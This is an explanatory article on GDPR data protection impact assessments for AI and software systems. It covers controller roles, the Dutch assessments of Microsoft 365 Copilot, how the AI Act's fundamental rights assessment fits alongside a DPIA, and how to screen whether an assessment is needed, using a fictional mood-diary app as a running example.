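# Privacy impact assessments for AI and software under the GDPR: what they require and whether developers do them

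## What an impact assessment is and where the duty comes from

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written analysis that an organisation must complete before it handles information about people in a way likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk. The duty comes from Article 35 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. The organisation describes what it plans to do with the data, assesses whether the plan is necessary, identifies how the plan could harm people, and records its safeguards. The duty can apply to any kind of organisation, but Article 35 specifically mentions "new technologies", so it often concerns people who build or buy software and AI systems.

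As a fictional example, a small company in the EU runs a mood-diary app for 40,000 users, who record how they feel each day and can talk to a chatbot. The chatbot runs on an outside vendor's large language model, a system that generates text. The app also contains an analytics kit, ready-made code that sends data about how people use the app to a third party. The company keeps the chats for 24 months.

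### The terms of the law

Article 4 of the regulation defines most of the terms. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person can be identifiable from a name, an account number, location data or an online identifier, so a diary entry stored under a user number is personal data even if the user never typed a name. The data subject is the person the data is about. In the app this is normally the user, but it may also be a partner or colleague whom the user describes to the chatbot in enough detail for someone to recognise them.

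Article 9 gives stricter protection to "special categories" of personal data, such as data on health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Organisations may not process these data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Health data include data on mental health, so many entries in a mood diary probably qualify.

Processing covers practically anything an organisation does with data, including collecting, storing, consulting, disclosing and erasing it. The app company processes a chat when it saves it, when it sends the text to the vendor's model, and when it deletes the record two years later. Storage alone counts as processing, even if no employee ever opens the file.

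The controller is the organisation that decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how to process the data. The app company is a controller because it decided to offer a chatbot, picked the vendor and set the 24-month period. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. A hosting firm that stores the diary database on the company's instructions is clearly a processor. The model vendor and the analytics firm are harder to classify because they may also use the data for their own purposes. The controller must carry out the DPIA, and its processors must help.

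In each member state, at least one independent public body, called a supervisory authority or regulator, enforces the GDPR. A user in France who thinks the app company mishandles chats can complain to the French regulator, the CNIL, even if the company's office is in another EU country.

A data protection officer (DPO) advises an organisation on data protection and monitors whether it complies. Public bodies must appoint one, as must companies whose core activities involve large-scale, regular and systematic monitoring of people or large-scale processing of special categories of data. Mood records are the app company's core business, so it needs a DPO if 40,000 users count as a large scale. The DPO may be an employee or an outside contractor. The organisation may not tell the DPO how to do the job or dismiss them for doing it, and the DPO reports directly to top management. If a product manager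 wants to release the chatbot before anyone has assessed it, the DPO can object directly to the chief executive. A controller that has a DPO must seek their advice when it carries out a DPIA.

### From notifying the regulator to assessing oneself

Before the GDPR, the 1995 Data Protection Directive required organisations to notify regulators of most of their processing. Regulators examined risky operations in advance, a procedure called prior checking. *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026), an explainer on the trade-news site PPC Land, describes the GDPR as a move from that system to "self-assessed accountability".

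EU lawmakers wrote in the regulation's preamble that the general duty to notify had cost money and administrative effort but had not always improved the protection of personal data. They wanted to drop it and concentrate on the types of processing likely to cause a high risk. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) opened the legislative process on 25 January 2012. The EU adopted the regulation on 27 April 2016. It has applied since 25 May 2018, when, as Rijo notes, Article 35 replaced the notification duties.

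Accountability under Article 5(2) means that the controller must comply with the data-protection principles, such as collecting no more data than it needs and keeping data no longer than necessary, and must "be able to demonstrate" that it complies. Under the old system, the app company would have sent the regulator a notification, but now it must assess the risks itself and keep a record of the result. Article 36 retains some prior checking by requiring a controller that cannot reduce a high risk to consult the regulator before it starts processing the data.

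The organisation that wants to launch the product therefore makes the first judgement about its risk. Article 35 also does not require the organisation to publish the assessment or file it with anyone. A regulator sees the assessment if it asks for it or if the controller consults it. Users of the mood-diary app and researchers have no register where they can check whether the company wrote an assessment, so it is hard to establish how many developers comply.

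### Privacy impact assessments and DPIAs

Privacy impact assessments (PIAs) are older than the GDPR. In *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024) reviewed 45 publications on how organisations use PIAs in practice. They trace the PIA to technology assessment, the study of a technology's wider effects on society, and report that its use grew from the mid-1990s onwards. The countries with a longer history of PIAs are mainly English-speaking. The review uses David Wright's definition of a PIA as a method for assessing how a project, product or policy affects privacy and then, in consultation with stakeholders, acting to avoid or reduce the harm. In his account, the process starts as early as possible in a project and continues after launch.

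By the time the EU wrote Article 35, several regulators and public bodies had published PIA methods. New Zealand had a handbook in 2007 and Germany had guidelines in 2011. That year, the Article 29 Working Party, the body in which EU regulators then met, also endorsed a PIA framework for radio-frequency identification tags, small chips that identify objects by radio. In 2017 it published guidelines on the new DPIA, with an annex that referred controllers to well-known PIA methods. Iwaya and colleagues conclude that "DPIA" is partly a new label for something that already existed.

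However, a PIA is a general method that organisations use under many legal systems or without any legal obligation, while a DPIA is a specific duty under the GDPR. The GDPR sets out when a DPIA is required, what it must contain at minimum, and the fine for neglecting the duty.

The two also differ in subject, though it is less clear which is broader. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects privacy and data protection in separate articles, and Iwaya and colleagues regard privacy as the wider, many-sided concept. On that view, DPIAs are one kind of PIA. But Article 35 is about risks to people's "rights and freedoms", and the same researchers accept that these include fundamental rights beyond data protection. An assessment of the mood-diary app that dealt only with privacy might stop at who can read the chats. For a DPIA, the company would also have to consider, for instance, whether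 an employer could use signs of depression in the data to turn a user down for a job. Publications from before 2016 rarely looked at such risks, according to the review, so an organisation that reuses an old PIA method may well leave gaps in its DPIA.

PIA methods also vary in depth. One published template for mobile health apps is a short questionnaire. Iwaya and colleagues understand why such a light method might tempt smaller businesses, but warn that the result may not satisfy regulators.

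Given this history, sources unsurprisingly mix the terms. *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)*, on the website of the French regulator, CNIL, uses "privacy impact assessment" for the assessment required for high-risk processing. Iwaya and colleagues chose not to separate the two terms strictly and mostly write "PIA" for both. Laws elsewhere use other names. Virginia, for example, has required "data protection assessments" for targeted advertising and profiling since January 2023. The loose usage matters most in surveys and interviews, where a developer who reports having done a PIA may mean a full Article 35 assessment or an in-house checklist.

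### What the assessment must contain, and the fine for leaving it out

The European Union fixed a minimum content in Article 35(7), with four elements:

- The controller must give a systematic description of the planned processing and its purposes, including, where it relies on one, the legitimate interest it pursues.
- It must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate in relation to those purposes.
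- It must assess the risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects.
- It must set out the measures it plans to take against those risks, including safeguards, security measures and ways to demonstrate compliance with the GDPR.

Article 35 does not prescribe a layout, length or scoring method. One assessment may cover a set of similar operations that carry similar high risks, so the app company might not need a separate document for every feature that handles diary entries.

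A controller that fails to carry out a required assessment risks a fine under Article 83(4). The maximum is 10 million euros or, for a business, 2% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure only when turnover exceeds 500 million euros, so the maximum for the small app company is 10 million. That is presumably far more than it could pay, but regulators must keep every fine proportionate and consider factors such as the gravity of the violation, the number of people affected and whether the controller was negligent.

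The ceiling is twice as high, at 20 million euros or 4% of turnover, for breaches of the basic principles of processing, data subjects' rights and the rules on sending data outside the EU. A company that skipped its assessment may have broken some of these rules too, for example by keeping chats for longer than it needed them, which would breach one of the basic principles. If several breaches concern the same or linked processing, the total fine may not exceed the maximum for the most serious one.

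### The common template of 2026

Because the law left the format open, national regulators published their own guidance, and practice diverged. According to *EDPB Publish Template DPIA*, a briefing by the Irish law firm Hayes Solicitors, this particularly affected controllers operating in several countries, who faced differing requirements. In 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the successor to the Article 29 Working Party, responded with a common template.

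The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) consists mostly of tables and tick-boxes for the controller to complete. The Board adopted it on 10 March 2026, published it on 14 April and took public comments until 9 June. In its announcement, *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), the Board told controllers that they need not use the template and may analyse and manage risk by whatever method they prefer.

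The template has seven parts, numbered 0 to 6. In part 0, the overview, the controller names itself and its processors, gives the planned launch date, and explains why it is doing the assessment and what it has left out. Part 1 is the systematic description of the data, the purposes, the data's path from collection to deletion, and the equipment and software involved. In part 2, the analysis of the processing, the controller states its legal basis for each purpose, justifies each item of data and its retention period, and lists the measures that support compliance, marking each as planned, partially implemented or implemented. Part 3 covers necessity, proportionality and the risks that exist even when everything works as designed. In part 4, the controller adds the risks from faults, misuse and attack, rates all the risks, chooses further safeguards and rates the risks again. Part 5 records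 the DPO's advice and, where appropriate, the views of data subjects. In part 6, the controller decides whether to abandon the processing, consult the regulator, go ahead, or go ahead only on stated conditions.

This goes beyond the four elements of Article 35(7), which do not mention details such as data quality or how far the controller has implemented each measure. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), a guide to filling in the form, calls the template one way to record "a minimum amount of information that should always be documented". That is slightly at odds with the template being voluntary. A controller may choose another layout, but would be unwise to assume that regulators will overlook missing information because the form was optional.

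The form may also come to matter more in practice. The EDPB plans to finalise it after considering the comments, and all the national regulators will then take steps to adopt it, either as their only template or as a "meta-template" with which their own must be compatible. After the consultation closed, Hayes Solicitors reported that the Board was still reviewing the submissions. The firm also mentioned concerns that the template does not suit every case, and advised Irish controllers to keep following their own regulator's guidance alongside it. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026, so version 1.0, the consultation draft, is still the current text.

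## Who has to do the assessment: developer, vendor or deploying organisation

The GDPR requires the controller to carry out a DPIA and has no separate role for developers. A programmer, software company or AI lab therefore has to carry one out only if it is a controller. Developers are often unsure whether they are controllers.

### Which developers are controllers

The mood-diary company is an easy case because it both builds and runs the app. The service very probably needs a DPIA, and the company is responsible for it. The Article 29 Working Party's 2017 guidelines allow the company to have its programmers or a consultant write the text, but as the controller it remains accountable for the result.

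Suppose the company hired a freelance programmer to write the diary. If the freelancer works only with invented entries, they process no personal data and are neither a controller nor a processor. Their position is less clear if they have access to the live database. Under the EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors, an IT firm whose support work gives it regular access to personal data is a processor, but an outside specialist who fixes a bug and might see a few records is not. In either case the company is responsible for the DPIA, though it will probably need the programmer's help to describe what the code does.

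A business that hosts a language model for clients is normally their processor. In the example, the contract lets the vendor use the diary users' messages only to generate replies, so the vendor is a processor and the diary company must assess the chatbot. If the vendor also kept the chats to train its next model, it would be using them for its own purpose. That would make it a controller for the training, and it might have to do a DPIA for it. The diary company would still have to justify giving the vendor its users' chats. It therefore needs to read the vendor's terms closely to know who is responsible for what.

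The analytics firm's position is different because, in the example, it also uses the data to improve its own products. In *Fashion ID* (2019), a German online clothes shop had embedded Facebook's "Like" button, which sent data about the shop's visitors to Facebook. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the shop was a joint controller with Facebook for collecting and transmitting the data, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards. By the same reasoning, the diary company and the analytics firm are probably joint controllers for collecting and transmitting usage data. The diary company's DPIA has to cover both steps, even if nobody there looks at the statistics. Under Article 26, the two firms must also agree who will meet which obligations.

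A laboratory that trains a model on personal data, such as text from social media, is a controller for the training whether or not anyone buys the model. Its clients are controllers for what they later do with the model. Neither assessment can replace the other, because the laboratory does not know that a client will offer the model to people who feel low, and the client does not know what the training data contained. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB nevertheless expected clients to make an appropriate check on whether the developer had trained the model lawfully. If the diary company trained a model on its own users' chats, it would have to assess that training too.

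A programmer who publishes the code of a mood diary for free, runs no service and never sees an entry is not a controller and does not have to do a DPIA. A clinic that installs the program for its patients is a controller. The programmer's position can change if the program sends crash reports with user numbers to their server, because they are then collecting personal data. Publishing a trained model is less straightforward than publishing ordinary code, because the EDPB said in its 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous.

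### What vendors and product makers must contribute

A controller that buys in technology may know little about how it works. Article 28(3)(f) therefore says that its contract with a processor must require the processor to help with several of the controller's duties, including the DPIA and prior consultation. How much help the processor must give depends on the nature of the processing and the information the processor has. The chatbot vendor should be able to tell the diary company where its servers are, how long it keeps messages, which of its staff can read them and which subcontractors it uses. The vendor does not have to decide whether a mood diary needs a chatbot.

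The article sets no deadline or format for this help, so the details depend largely on the contract. Some vendors publish material for all their customers. Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) is a template that public bodies can adapt when they assess Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant for office work. It broadly follows the Irish regulator's sample form, and Microsoft warns in it that customers remain responsible for the legal requirements of their DPIA. Under the Working Party's 2017 guidelines, a product maker's assessment can likewise inform the controller's DPIA, but the controller must still assess its own use of the product. A vendor has an obvious interest in a favourable assessment, so a customer should not copy its conclusions unchecked.

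A company that only sells software and never handles its customers' data is not a processor, and Article 28 does not bind it. In Recital 78 of the GDPR's preamble, EU lawmakers wrote that such producers "should be encouraged" to consider data protection when they design products, and to make sure that controllers and processors can meet their obligations. A regulator cannot fine a producer for ignoring this encouragement. The binding rule on data protection by design, Article 25, applies to controllers. So if a software house sells a clinic a diary program that cannot delete old entries, the clinic, not the software house, breaks the law by keeping them too long.

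Under Recital 78, public bodies should also consider data protection by design in their tenders. A large enough buyer can decline a product until the vendor improves it, as roughly happened with Copilot in the Netherlands.

### The Dutch assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Copilot works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, where it writes and summarises text and can use an organisation's own files and emails. Two large Dutch buyers published DPIAs of it in December 2024: SLM Rijk, the office in the Ministry of Justice and Security that deals with Microsoft for the central government; and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions.

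SLM Rijk reported four high risks in *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo to government IT chiefs. The risks arose mostly because Microsoft was not open enough about what it did with personal data. As a result, people could not fully exercise their right to see the data held on them, and organisations could not adequately ensure that the data were accurate. Organisations also knew too little about the data Microsoft said it needed to provide the service, and had too little control over them. SURF's document ran to 213 pages and, according to the Dutch trade-news site Computable, also contained seven groups of smaller risks.

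SLM Rijk repeatedly asked Microsoft for remedies and suggested some itself, but received no firm commitments. It concluded that government bodies could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the GDPR. Existing pilots could continue if they were small, well supervised and not centred on personal data. SURF also advised its members against Copilot. Privacy-Web's *Privacy risico's voor Microsoft Copilot in kaart* (2025) reported that by late February 2025 the city of Amsterdam had decided not to start a planned pilot.

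Microsoft could not have removed all the risks by itself. Copilot relies on an organisation's existing access permissions, so if someone has left a personnel file in a folder open to all staff, Copilot may use it to answer any of their questions. SLM Rijk told public bodies to put their access rights in order and train staff to recognise inaccurate output, and expected this work to take more effort than changing the settings. *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), advice from IBD, the information-security service for Dutch municipalities, also warns about poorly restricted documents. It adds that Copilot stores users' prompts and its own replies, and that it was unclear how long Microsoft kept them. An outside assessor can describe such problems in general, but only the municipality can find out which of its folders are open to everyone.

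Talks between the buyers and Microsoft began in January 2025. Microsoft's account of the outcome is by de Ranitz, in *Microsoft Update*, who wrote that the company had addressed four concerns before a target date of 4 April:

- how long it kept diagnostic data, which are records of how the software runs and how people use it
- what it gave people who asked to see their data
- how clearly it explained which data it collected and why
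- the accuracy of personal data in Copilot's answers

The buyers accepted only part of this. Privacy Company, the consultancy that had carried out the government's DPIA, reassessed the education version for SURF and intercepted the network traffic while Copilot was running. It found 208 types of telemetry event, the automatic messages that software sends about its use, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* (2025). By then, Microsoft had expanded its documentation and explained that some fields were empty when people asked for their data because it collected nothing for them.

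Copilot's accuracy was harder to fix. When the testers asked about international data transfers, it suggested five recent papers with different titles but gave the same source for all of them. Microsoft had promised to change the interface so that it prompted users to check answers, but had not yet done so, according to PPC Land.

In September, Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) listed two medium risks and nine low ones. The medium risks were that Copilot's replies could contain inaccurate or incomplete personal data, and that Microsoft kept usage data for 18 months, under codes instead of names. Many of the low ratings held only if institutions took the recommended precautions, such as blocking Copilot's access to the Bing search engine, writing a policy on generative AI and monitoring the quality of the work people produced with it. SURF withdrew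 its general advice against Copilot and recommended restraint instead, but warned that the medium risks could become high again if Microsoft did too little.

In their latest reassessment of Copilot, in May 2026, SLM Rijk and SURF left their advice unchanged and still found the same two medium risks, according to Kimmijser (2026) in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*. Kimmijser works for Microsoft and stresses that public bodies can use the product, but independent reporting is consistent with the account. In September, Kuipers (2026) wrote in *Eerste UT’ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI*, an article in the University of Twente's news outlet, that SURF still saw some privacy risks despite Microsoft's improvements. The university was nevertheless about to start a pilot with 250 staff, and its security chief pointed to the thorough assessment that already existed.

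That assessment helps the university but does not fulfil the university's duty as a controller. De Ranitz likewise describes the central DPIA as support for institutions that must do their own for their specific uses. *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026) is a 245-page DPIA of the same product by the Danish government's finance-management agency (Økonomistyrelsen) and its IT service (Statens It). Its first page lists Økonomistyrelsen as the controller.

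Even with the purchasing power of the Dutch government and most Dutch universities, the buyers needed about nine months to reduce four high risks. A company with 40,000 users will usually have to accept its model vendor's standard terms or find another vendor. But it can look for a large buyer's published assessment of the same product, which may contain information the vendor would not give a small customer.

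### How the AI Act feeds into the DPIA

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) divides responsibility between roles that do not match the GDPR's one to one. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under its own name. A deployer, here called the deploying organisation, uses the system in its work. The diary company is probably the provider of its chatbot, even though another firm built the underlying model, and it is also the controller of the chats. The AI Act leaves the GDPR's duties in place, so a controller may have to do a DPIA even if the AI Act requires nothing of it.

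Many of the systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk are in its Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions that cover its purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable risks and the human oversight it needs. If the deploying organisation has to do a DPIA, Article 26(9) requires it to use this information. An employer that buys a program to rank job applications should therefore learn from the provider how accurate the rankings are. The employer must still work out how a wrong ranking would affect its own applicants, and whether a recruiter will have time to notice it.

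The provider may depend on a supplier for the model or other components. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the two to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act adds a separate assessment, the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must do one before they first use a high-risk system listed in Annex III, unless the system helps run critical infrastructure. Any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance, must also do one.

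In the FRIA, the deploying organisation describes where in its work it will use the system, for how long and how often. It identifies the groups of people the system may affect and the specific harms they face. It also explains how staff will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The organisation must then report the result to the national authority that supervises the AI market, whereas controllers have no general duty to report a DPIA.

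A DPIA also deals with people's rights and freedoms, so it overlaps considerably with a FRIA. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Adds Fines Beyond GDPR's Ceiling*, describes the FRIA as legally separate even where it builds on a DPIA. A DPIA starts from the processing of personal data, while a FRIA starts from the use of an AI system and can include people whose data the organisation does not hold, such as the children of someone who is refused a benefit.

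No organisation has to carry out a FRIA yet. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, postponed most of the rules on high-risk AI. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which include Articles 26 and 27, now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The FRIA duty concerns only Annex III systems, so it applies from 2 December 2027.

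Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. But the provider and deploying organisation of a system meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. The regulation does not postpone the duty to carry out a DPIA.

The diary company will probably not owe a FRIA even in 2027. Annex III includes emotion recognition, but the AI Act defines this as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and the chatbot works from typed text. The company is also not a public body and does not provide a public service. If it added a feature that inferred mood from voices, and a public hospital used it with patients, the hospital would owe a FRIA and very probably a DPIA.

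The hospital could combine the two assessments. Article 27(4), as amended in 2026, allows a deploying organisation to cite or copy the relevant sections of its DPIA in its FRIA. The European Commission's AI Office must also produce a FRIA questionnaire that offers the same options. A Catalan form, the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, already puts both assessments in one 64-page document. The organisation first describes the project once, covering the data, the AI system, its stage of development and the parties involved. It then works out whether it must do a DPIA, a FRIA or both.

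The DPIA part covers necessity and proportionality, people's data-protection rights and security risks. The FRIA part has a scoping questionnaire and a set of risk tables, in which the organisation rates factors such as how many people are exposed to a harm and how hard it would be to reverse. The hospital would describe its voice recordings only once. In the DPIA part it would justify how long it keeps the recordings, and in the FRIA part it might consider whether the system misreads patients with a speech impairment.

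The DPIA takes up about 40 of the template's pages and the FRIA only five, but page counts are a poor measure of the work involved because the FRIA pages are largely blank tables. The method may also fit some systems badly. SLM Rijk began a fundamental-rights assessment of Copilot alongside its DPIA to gain experience, although the AI Act did not require one. It found the Dutch method it used poorly suited to a general-purpose system, and suspended the work until it could find additional methods and guidance from the AI Office and the Dutch regulator.

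## Deciding whether an assessment is required

A controller decides whether it needs a DPIA through a short initial check called screening. It compares its plans with the general test in Article 35(1), three situations that always require an assessment, nine criteria that EU regulators agreed in 2017, and its national regulator's lists. An exemption may also apply.

### The general test

Article 35(1) requires a DPIA for any type of processing that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The controller must consider the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and pay particular attention to new technologies. The GDPR does not define "high risk", but Recital 75 lists relevant kinds of harm, including discrimination, identity theft, financial loss and damage to reputation.

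The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which applies a nearly identical British version of Article 35, tells controllers to screen only for features that point to a potentially high risk. They then work out how high the risk actually is in the DPIA. This is sensible, because otherwise a controller would seem to need the result of the assessment to know whether it must do one. Encrypting the diary database is therefore a poor reason for the app company to skip its DPIA. Encryption may well reduce the risk, but the company would need the assessment to know by how much.

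### Three situations that always require a DPIA

Article 35(3) removes the need for judgement in three situations:

- The controller systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means, including profiling, and uses the results for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A bank that scores loan applicants does this.
- It processes special categories of data, or data on criminal convictions and offences, on a large scale, as a hospital does.
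- It systematically monitors a publicly accessible area on a large scale, for example with a network of street cameras.

The first situation in Article 35(3) is not limited to fully automated decisions. Article 22 restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but Article 35(3) does not contain that word, so a bank cannot avoid a DPIA just by having an employee approve each score.

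"Large scale" is harder to judge, because the GDPR gives no number. Regulators consider how many people the processing affects, in total or as a share of the relevant population, the amount and variety of data, how long the processing lasts and how large an area it covers. Under Recital 91, a single doctor's or lawyer's records of patients or clients are not large-scale. The Dutch regulator has used 10,000 patients as a threshold for some healthcare providers. The mood-diary company is not a healthcare provider, but with 40,000 users it would struggle to argue that its processing is not large-scale.

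### The nine criteria

For everything else, controllers rely mainly on the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, known by their document number, WP248. The Working Party adopted the final version on 4 October 2017, and the EDPB endorsed it on its first day, 25 May 2018, as Rijo recounts. The EDPB reproduces the nine criteria as tick-boxes in its 2026 template. They are:

1. Evaluation or scoring, including profiling and prediction, for example of someone's health, finances or performance at work.
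2. Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.
3. Systematic monitoring, which includes observing people through data collected over networks.
4. Sensitive or highly personal data. Besides the special categories and criminal records, the Working Party included private material such as emails and diaries.
5. Processing on a large scale.
6. Matching or combining datasets, particularly in ways that people would not expect.
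7. Data about vulnerable people, who cannot easily refuse because the controller has much more power than they do. The Working Party's examples include children, employees, patients and people with a mental illness.
8. Innovative use of technology, or new ways of organising the processing.
9. Processing that in itself prevents people from exercising a right or using a service or contract, such as a credit check that decides who can have a loan.

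As a rule of thumb, the Working Party considers that processing that meets two criteria will require a DPIA in most cases. The more criteria the processing meets, the more likely it is to pose a high risk, but meeting only one can be enough to require a DPIA.

The guidelines also give examples of processing that probably needs no DPIA. An online magazine that emails the same daily digest to all its subscribers may process data on a large scale, but does little else that could harm them. A shop that sells vintage car parts and shows visitors advertisements based on what they viewed on its own site probably doesn't need one either, because the profiling is limited. The single doctor from Recital 91 does not need a DPIA, despite meeting two criteria, sensitive data and vulnerable people.

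Counting criteria is also a crude method because the criteria overlap and carry equal weight. An employer that tracks its drivers to rate their performance meets at least three: evaluation, monitoring and vulnerable people. Scoring people's taste in music counts as much as scoring their honesty, although it is less dangerous. Controllers can depart from the count if they have good reasons, but the Working Party asked them to record those reasons and the DPO's view. The Working Party recommended doing a DPIA if it is still unclear whether one is required.

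### National lists and exemptions

Article 35(4) requires each supervisory authority to publish a list of processing operations that need a DPIA. Article 35(5) allows it to publish a list of those that do not. In September 2018 the EDPB issued 22 opinions on draft lists. According to Rijo, the EDPB asked some authorities to add operations and others to remove operations that did not present a high risk.

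The lists still differ. The French list includes profiling for human-resources purposes. The German regulators' joint list includes the use of AI to steer interactions with people or to evaluate them, with AI customer support as an example. A German maker of a mood-diary chatbot would probably need a DPIA under that entry alone, whatever its size. The ICO's list includes "online tracking by third parties", which would be relevant to the app's analytics kit in Britain.

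These lists are not exhaustive, so a controller whose processing is not on its regulator's list must still apply the general test and the nine criteria.

The CNIL's list of routine processing exempt from DPIAs includes ordinary personnel management by employers with fewer than 250 staff, provided they do no profiling. A small French app company could therefore run its payroll without a DPIA but still need one for its app.

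Article 35(10) contains a narrower exemption for processing under a legal obligation or for a public task. It applies if a law regulates the specific processing and the legislator already carried out a DPIA as part of a general impact assessment when it adopted that law. For example, if a parliament orders clinics to report certain infections to a national register, and the government carried out a DPIA while drafting the law, the clinics don't have to do their own unless their country requires it. The mood-diary company cannot use this exemption, because no law requires it to collect data about moods.

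An existing DPIA for similar processing may also be enough. For instance, a railway company that has assessed the cameras in one station may be able to apply the result to its other stations. It should first check for important differences, such as a camera that faces the entrance to a clinic.

### When to screen

The controller must complete a required DPIA before the processing starts. The Working Party advised starting as early as practicable in the design, even if some details are undecided, and said that the possibility of later changes was not a reason to wait. Starting early also saves money. If the app company finds during design that it does not need to keep chats for 24 months, it can change one setting, but after launch it would have to delete records and perhaps rewrite its privacy notice.

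Tests with real people count as processing too. If the company lets 50 volunteers write real diary entries before launch, it is already handling their health data. A trial with 50 people is not large-scale processing, but the company plans to offer the same service to many more, so it makes little sense to postpone the DPIA until after the trial.

A decision that no assessment is required applies only to the processing that the controller screened. The EDPB template has separate boxes for existing processing whose risks have changed because the controller altered it or because the organisational or social context is different. Using a new chatbot vendor would be an alteration by the controller. The context can also change because of events outside the organisation. For example, if insurers began asking applicants for their mood records, the same diary entries could do users more harm.

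### New technology, training and deployment

Not every AI system needs a DPIA, even though Article 35(1) mentions new technologies and innovation is one of the nine criteria. A system that processes no personal data is outside the GDPR, and innovation counts as only one criterion, whereas a DPIA is usually required when processing meets two. The ICO's list likewise expressly requires a DPIA for innovative technology, including AI, when the processing also meets another of the European criteria.

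The CNIL does not regard all AI as innovative in its how-to sheets on developing AI systems, the first of which it published in 2024. Techniques that developers have tested for years in real conditions do not meet the criterion, but newer ones do if their risks are still poorly understood, and the CNIL counted deep learning among these.

On that reasoning, a technique should stop counting as innovative as people gain experience with it. A company could perhaps already argue this for a language model that sorts invoices, but hardly for one that talks to people about depression. In practice, the argument seldom decides whether a DPIA is required. The mood-diary app would need one even if chatbots no longer counted as innovative, because it processes sensitive data about vulnerable people on a large scale.

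The CNIL tells model developers to apply the nine criteria to their training data and how they collect it. A laboratory that gathers millions of social-media posts to train a language model will almost certainly meet at least two criteria. A firm that pays 100 volunteers to write letters about invented subjects, then trains a spelling checker on the letters, may meet none. The CNIL also presumes that a DPIA is necessary for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk if their development or use involves personal data. The AI Act's rules for such systems have been postponed, but the features that make the systems risky remain.

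Training and deployment may need separate assessments because they can involve different people, data and purposes. According to the CNIL, a developer that knows how it will use the system can cover both phases in one DPIA. If it cannot foresee the later uses, as with a general-purpose model, it assesses only the development phase.

Whether a DPIA is required can also differ between the phases. Suppose a company trains speech-recognition software on thousands of hours of recorded phone calls, then sells it as a program that runs entirely on the customer's phone. The company probably needs a DPIA for the training, but it receives no personal data from the finished product. By contrast, a hiring tool trained on invented CVs may need a DPIA only when an employer uses it to rank real applicants.

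If the mood-diary company wanted to train a model on its users' chats, it could extend its existing DPIA, but it would need to add a lot. The training data might include former users' chats. Removing a chat's influence from a trained model is also much harder than deleting the chat from a database, so the company would need a different way to handle withdrawn consent.

### Screening three systems

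Two more fictional systems show how the answer can vary. A retail chain uses purchased software to score about 3,000 job applications a year, and its recruiters read only the highest-scoring fifth. A software firm makes a code editor with 300,000 users. When the editor crashes, it sends the firm its version number, the operating system, the place in the editor's own code where the error occurred, and a random installation number, but nothing from the user's files. The firm deletes the reports after 90 days. The reports are still personal data if the installation number allows the firm to single out one user's installation.

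Each controller starts by checking the three situations listed in Article 35(3). The mood-diary app processes health data, very probably on a large scale, so it needs a DPIA. The retail chain also needs one, because it systematically evaluates applicants by automated means and uses the scores to decide which of them to keep considering. The code editor doesn't fit any of the three situations.

The first two controllers could stop there, but going through the nine criteria would still help them identify the risks that the full assessment must deal with.

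| Criterion | Mood-diary app | CV-ranking tool | Code editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring | Yes, if the app or chatbot assesses a user's mood | Yes, it scores applicants | No |
| Automated decisions with significant effects | No | Yes, a low score in practice ends an application | No |
| Systematic monitoring | Probably, through the analytics kit | No | No, it reports only crashes |
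| Sensitive or highly personal data | Yes, health data and diary entries | Possibly, as some CVs reveal a disability or union membership | No |
| Large scale | Yes, 40,000 users and chats kept for 24 months | Probably not | Yes, 300,000 users |
| Combining datasets | Unclear until the company asks the analytics firm | No | No |
| Vulnerable people | Yes, some users probably have a mental illness | Yes, applicants have little power to refuse | No |
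| Innovative technology | Yes, the chatbot | Depends on the technique | No |
| Barrier to a right, service or contract | No | Yes, it can cost someone a job | No |
| Result | DPIA required | DPIA required | DPIA not required |

The retail chain's recruiters never open four-fifths of the applications, so the score determines the outcome for most people, though the chain might argue that its recruiters make the decisions. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a case about a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The chain's argument would be much stronger if the software merely sorted applications by date.

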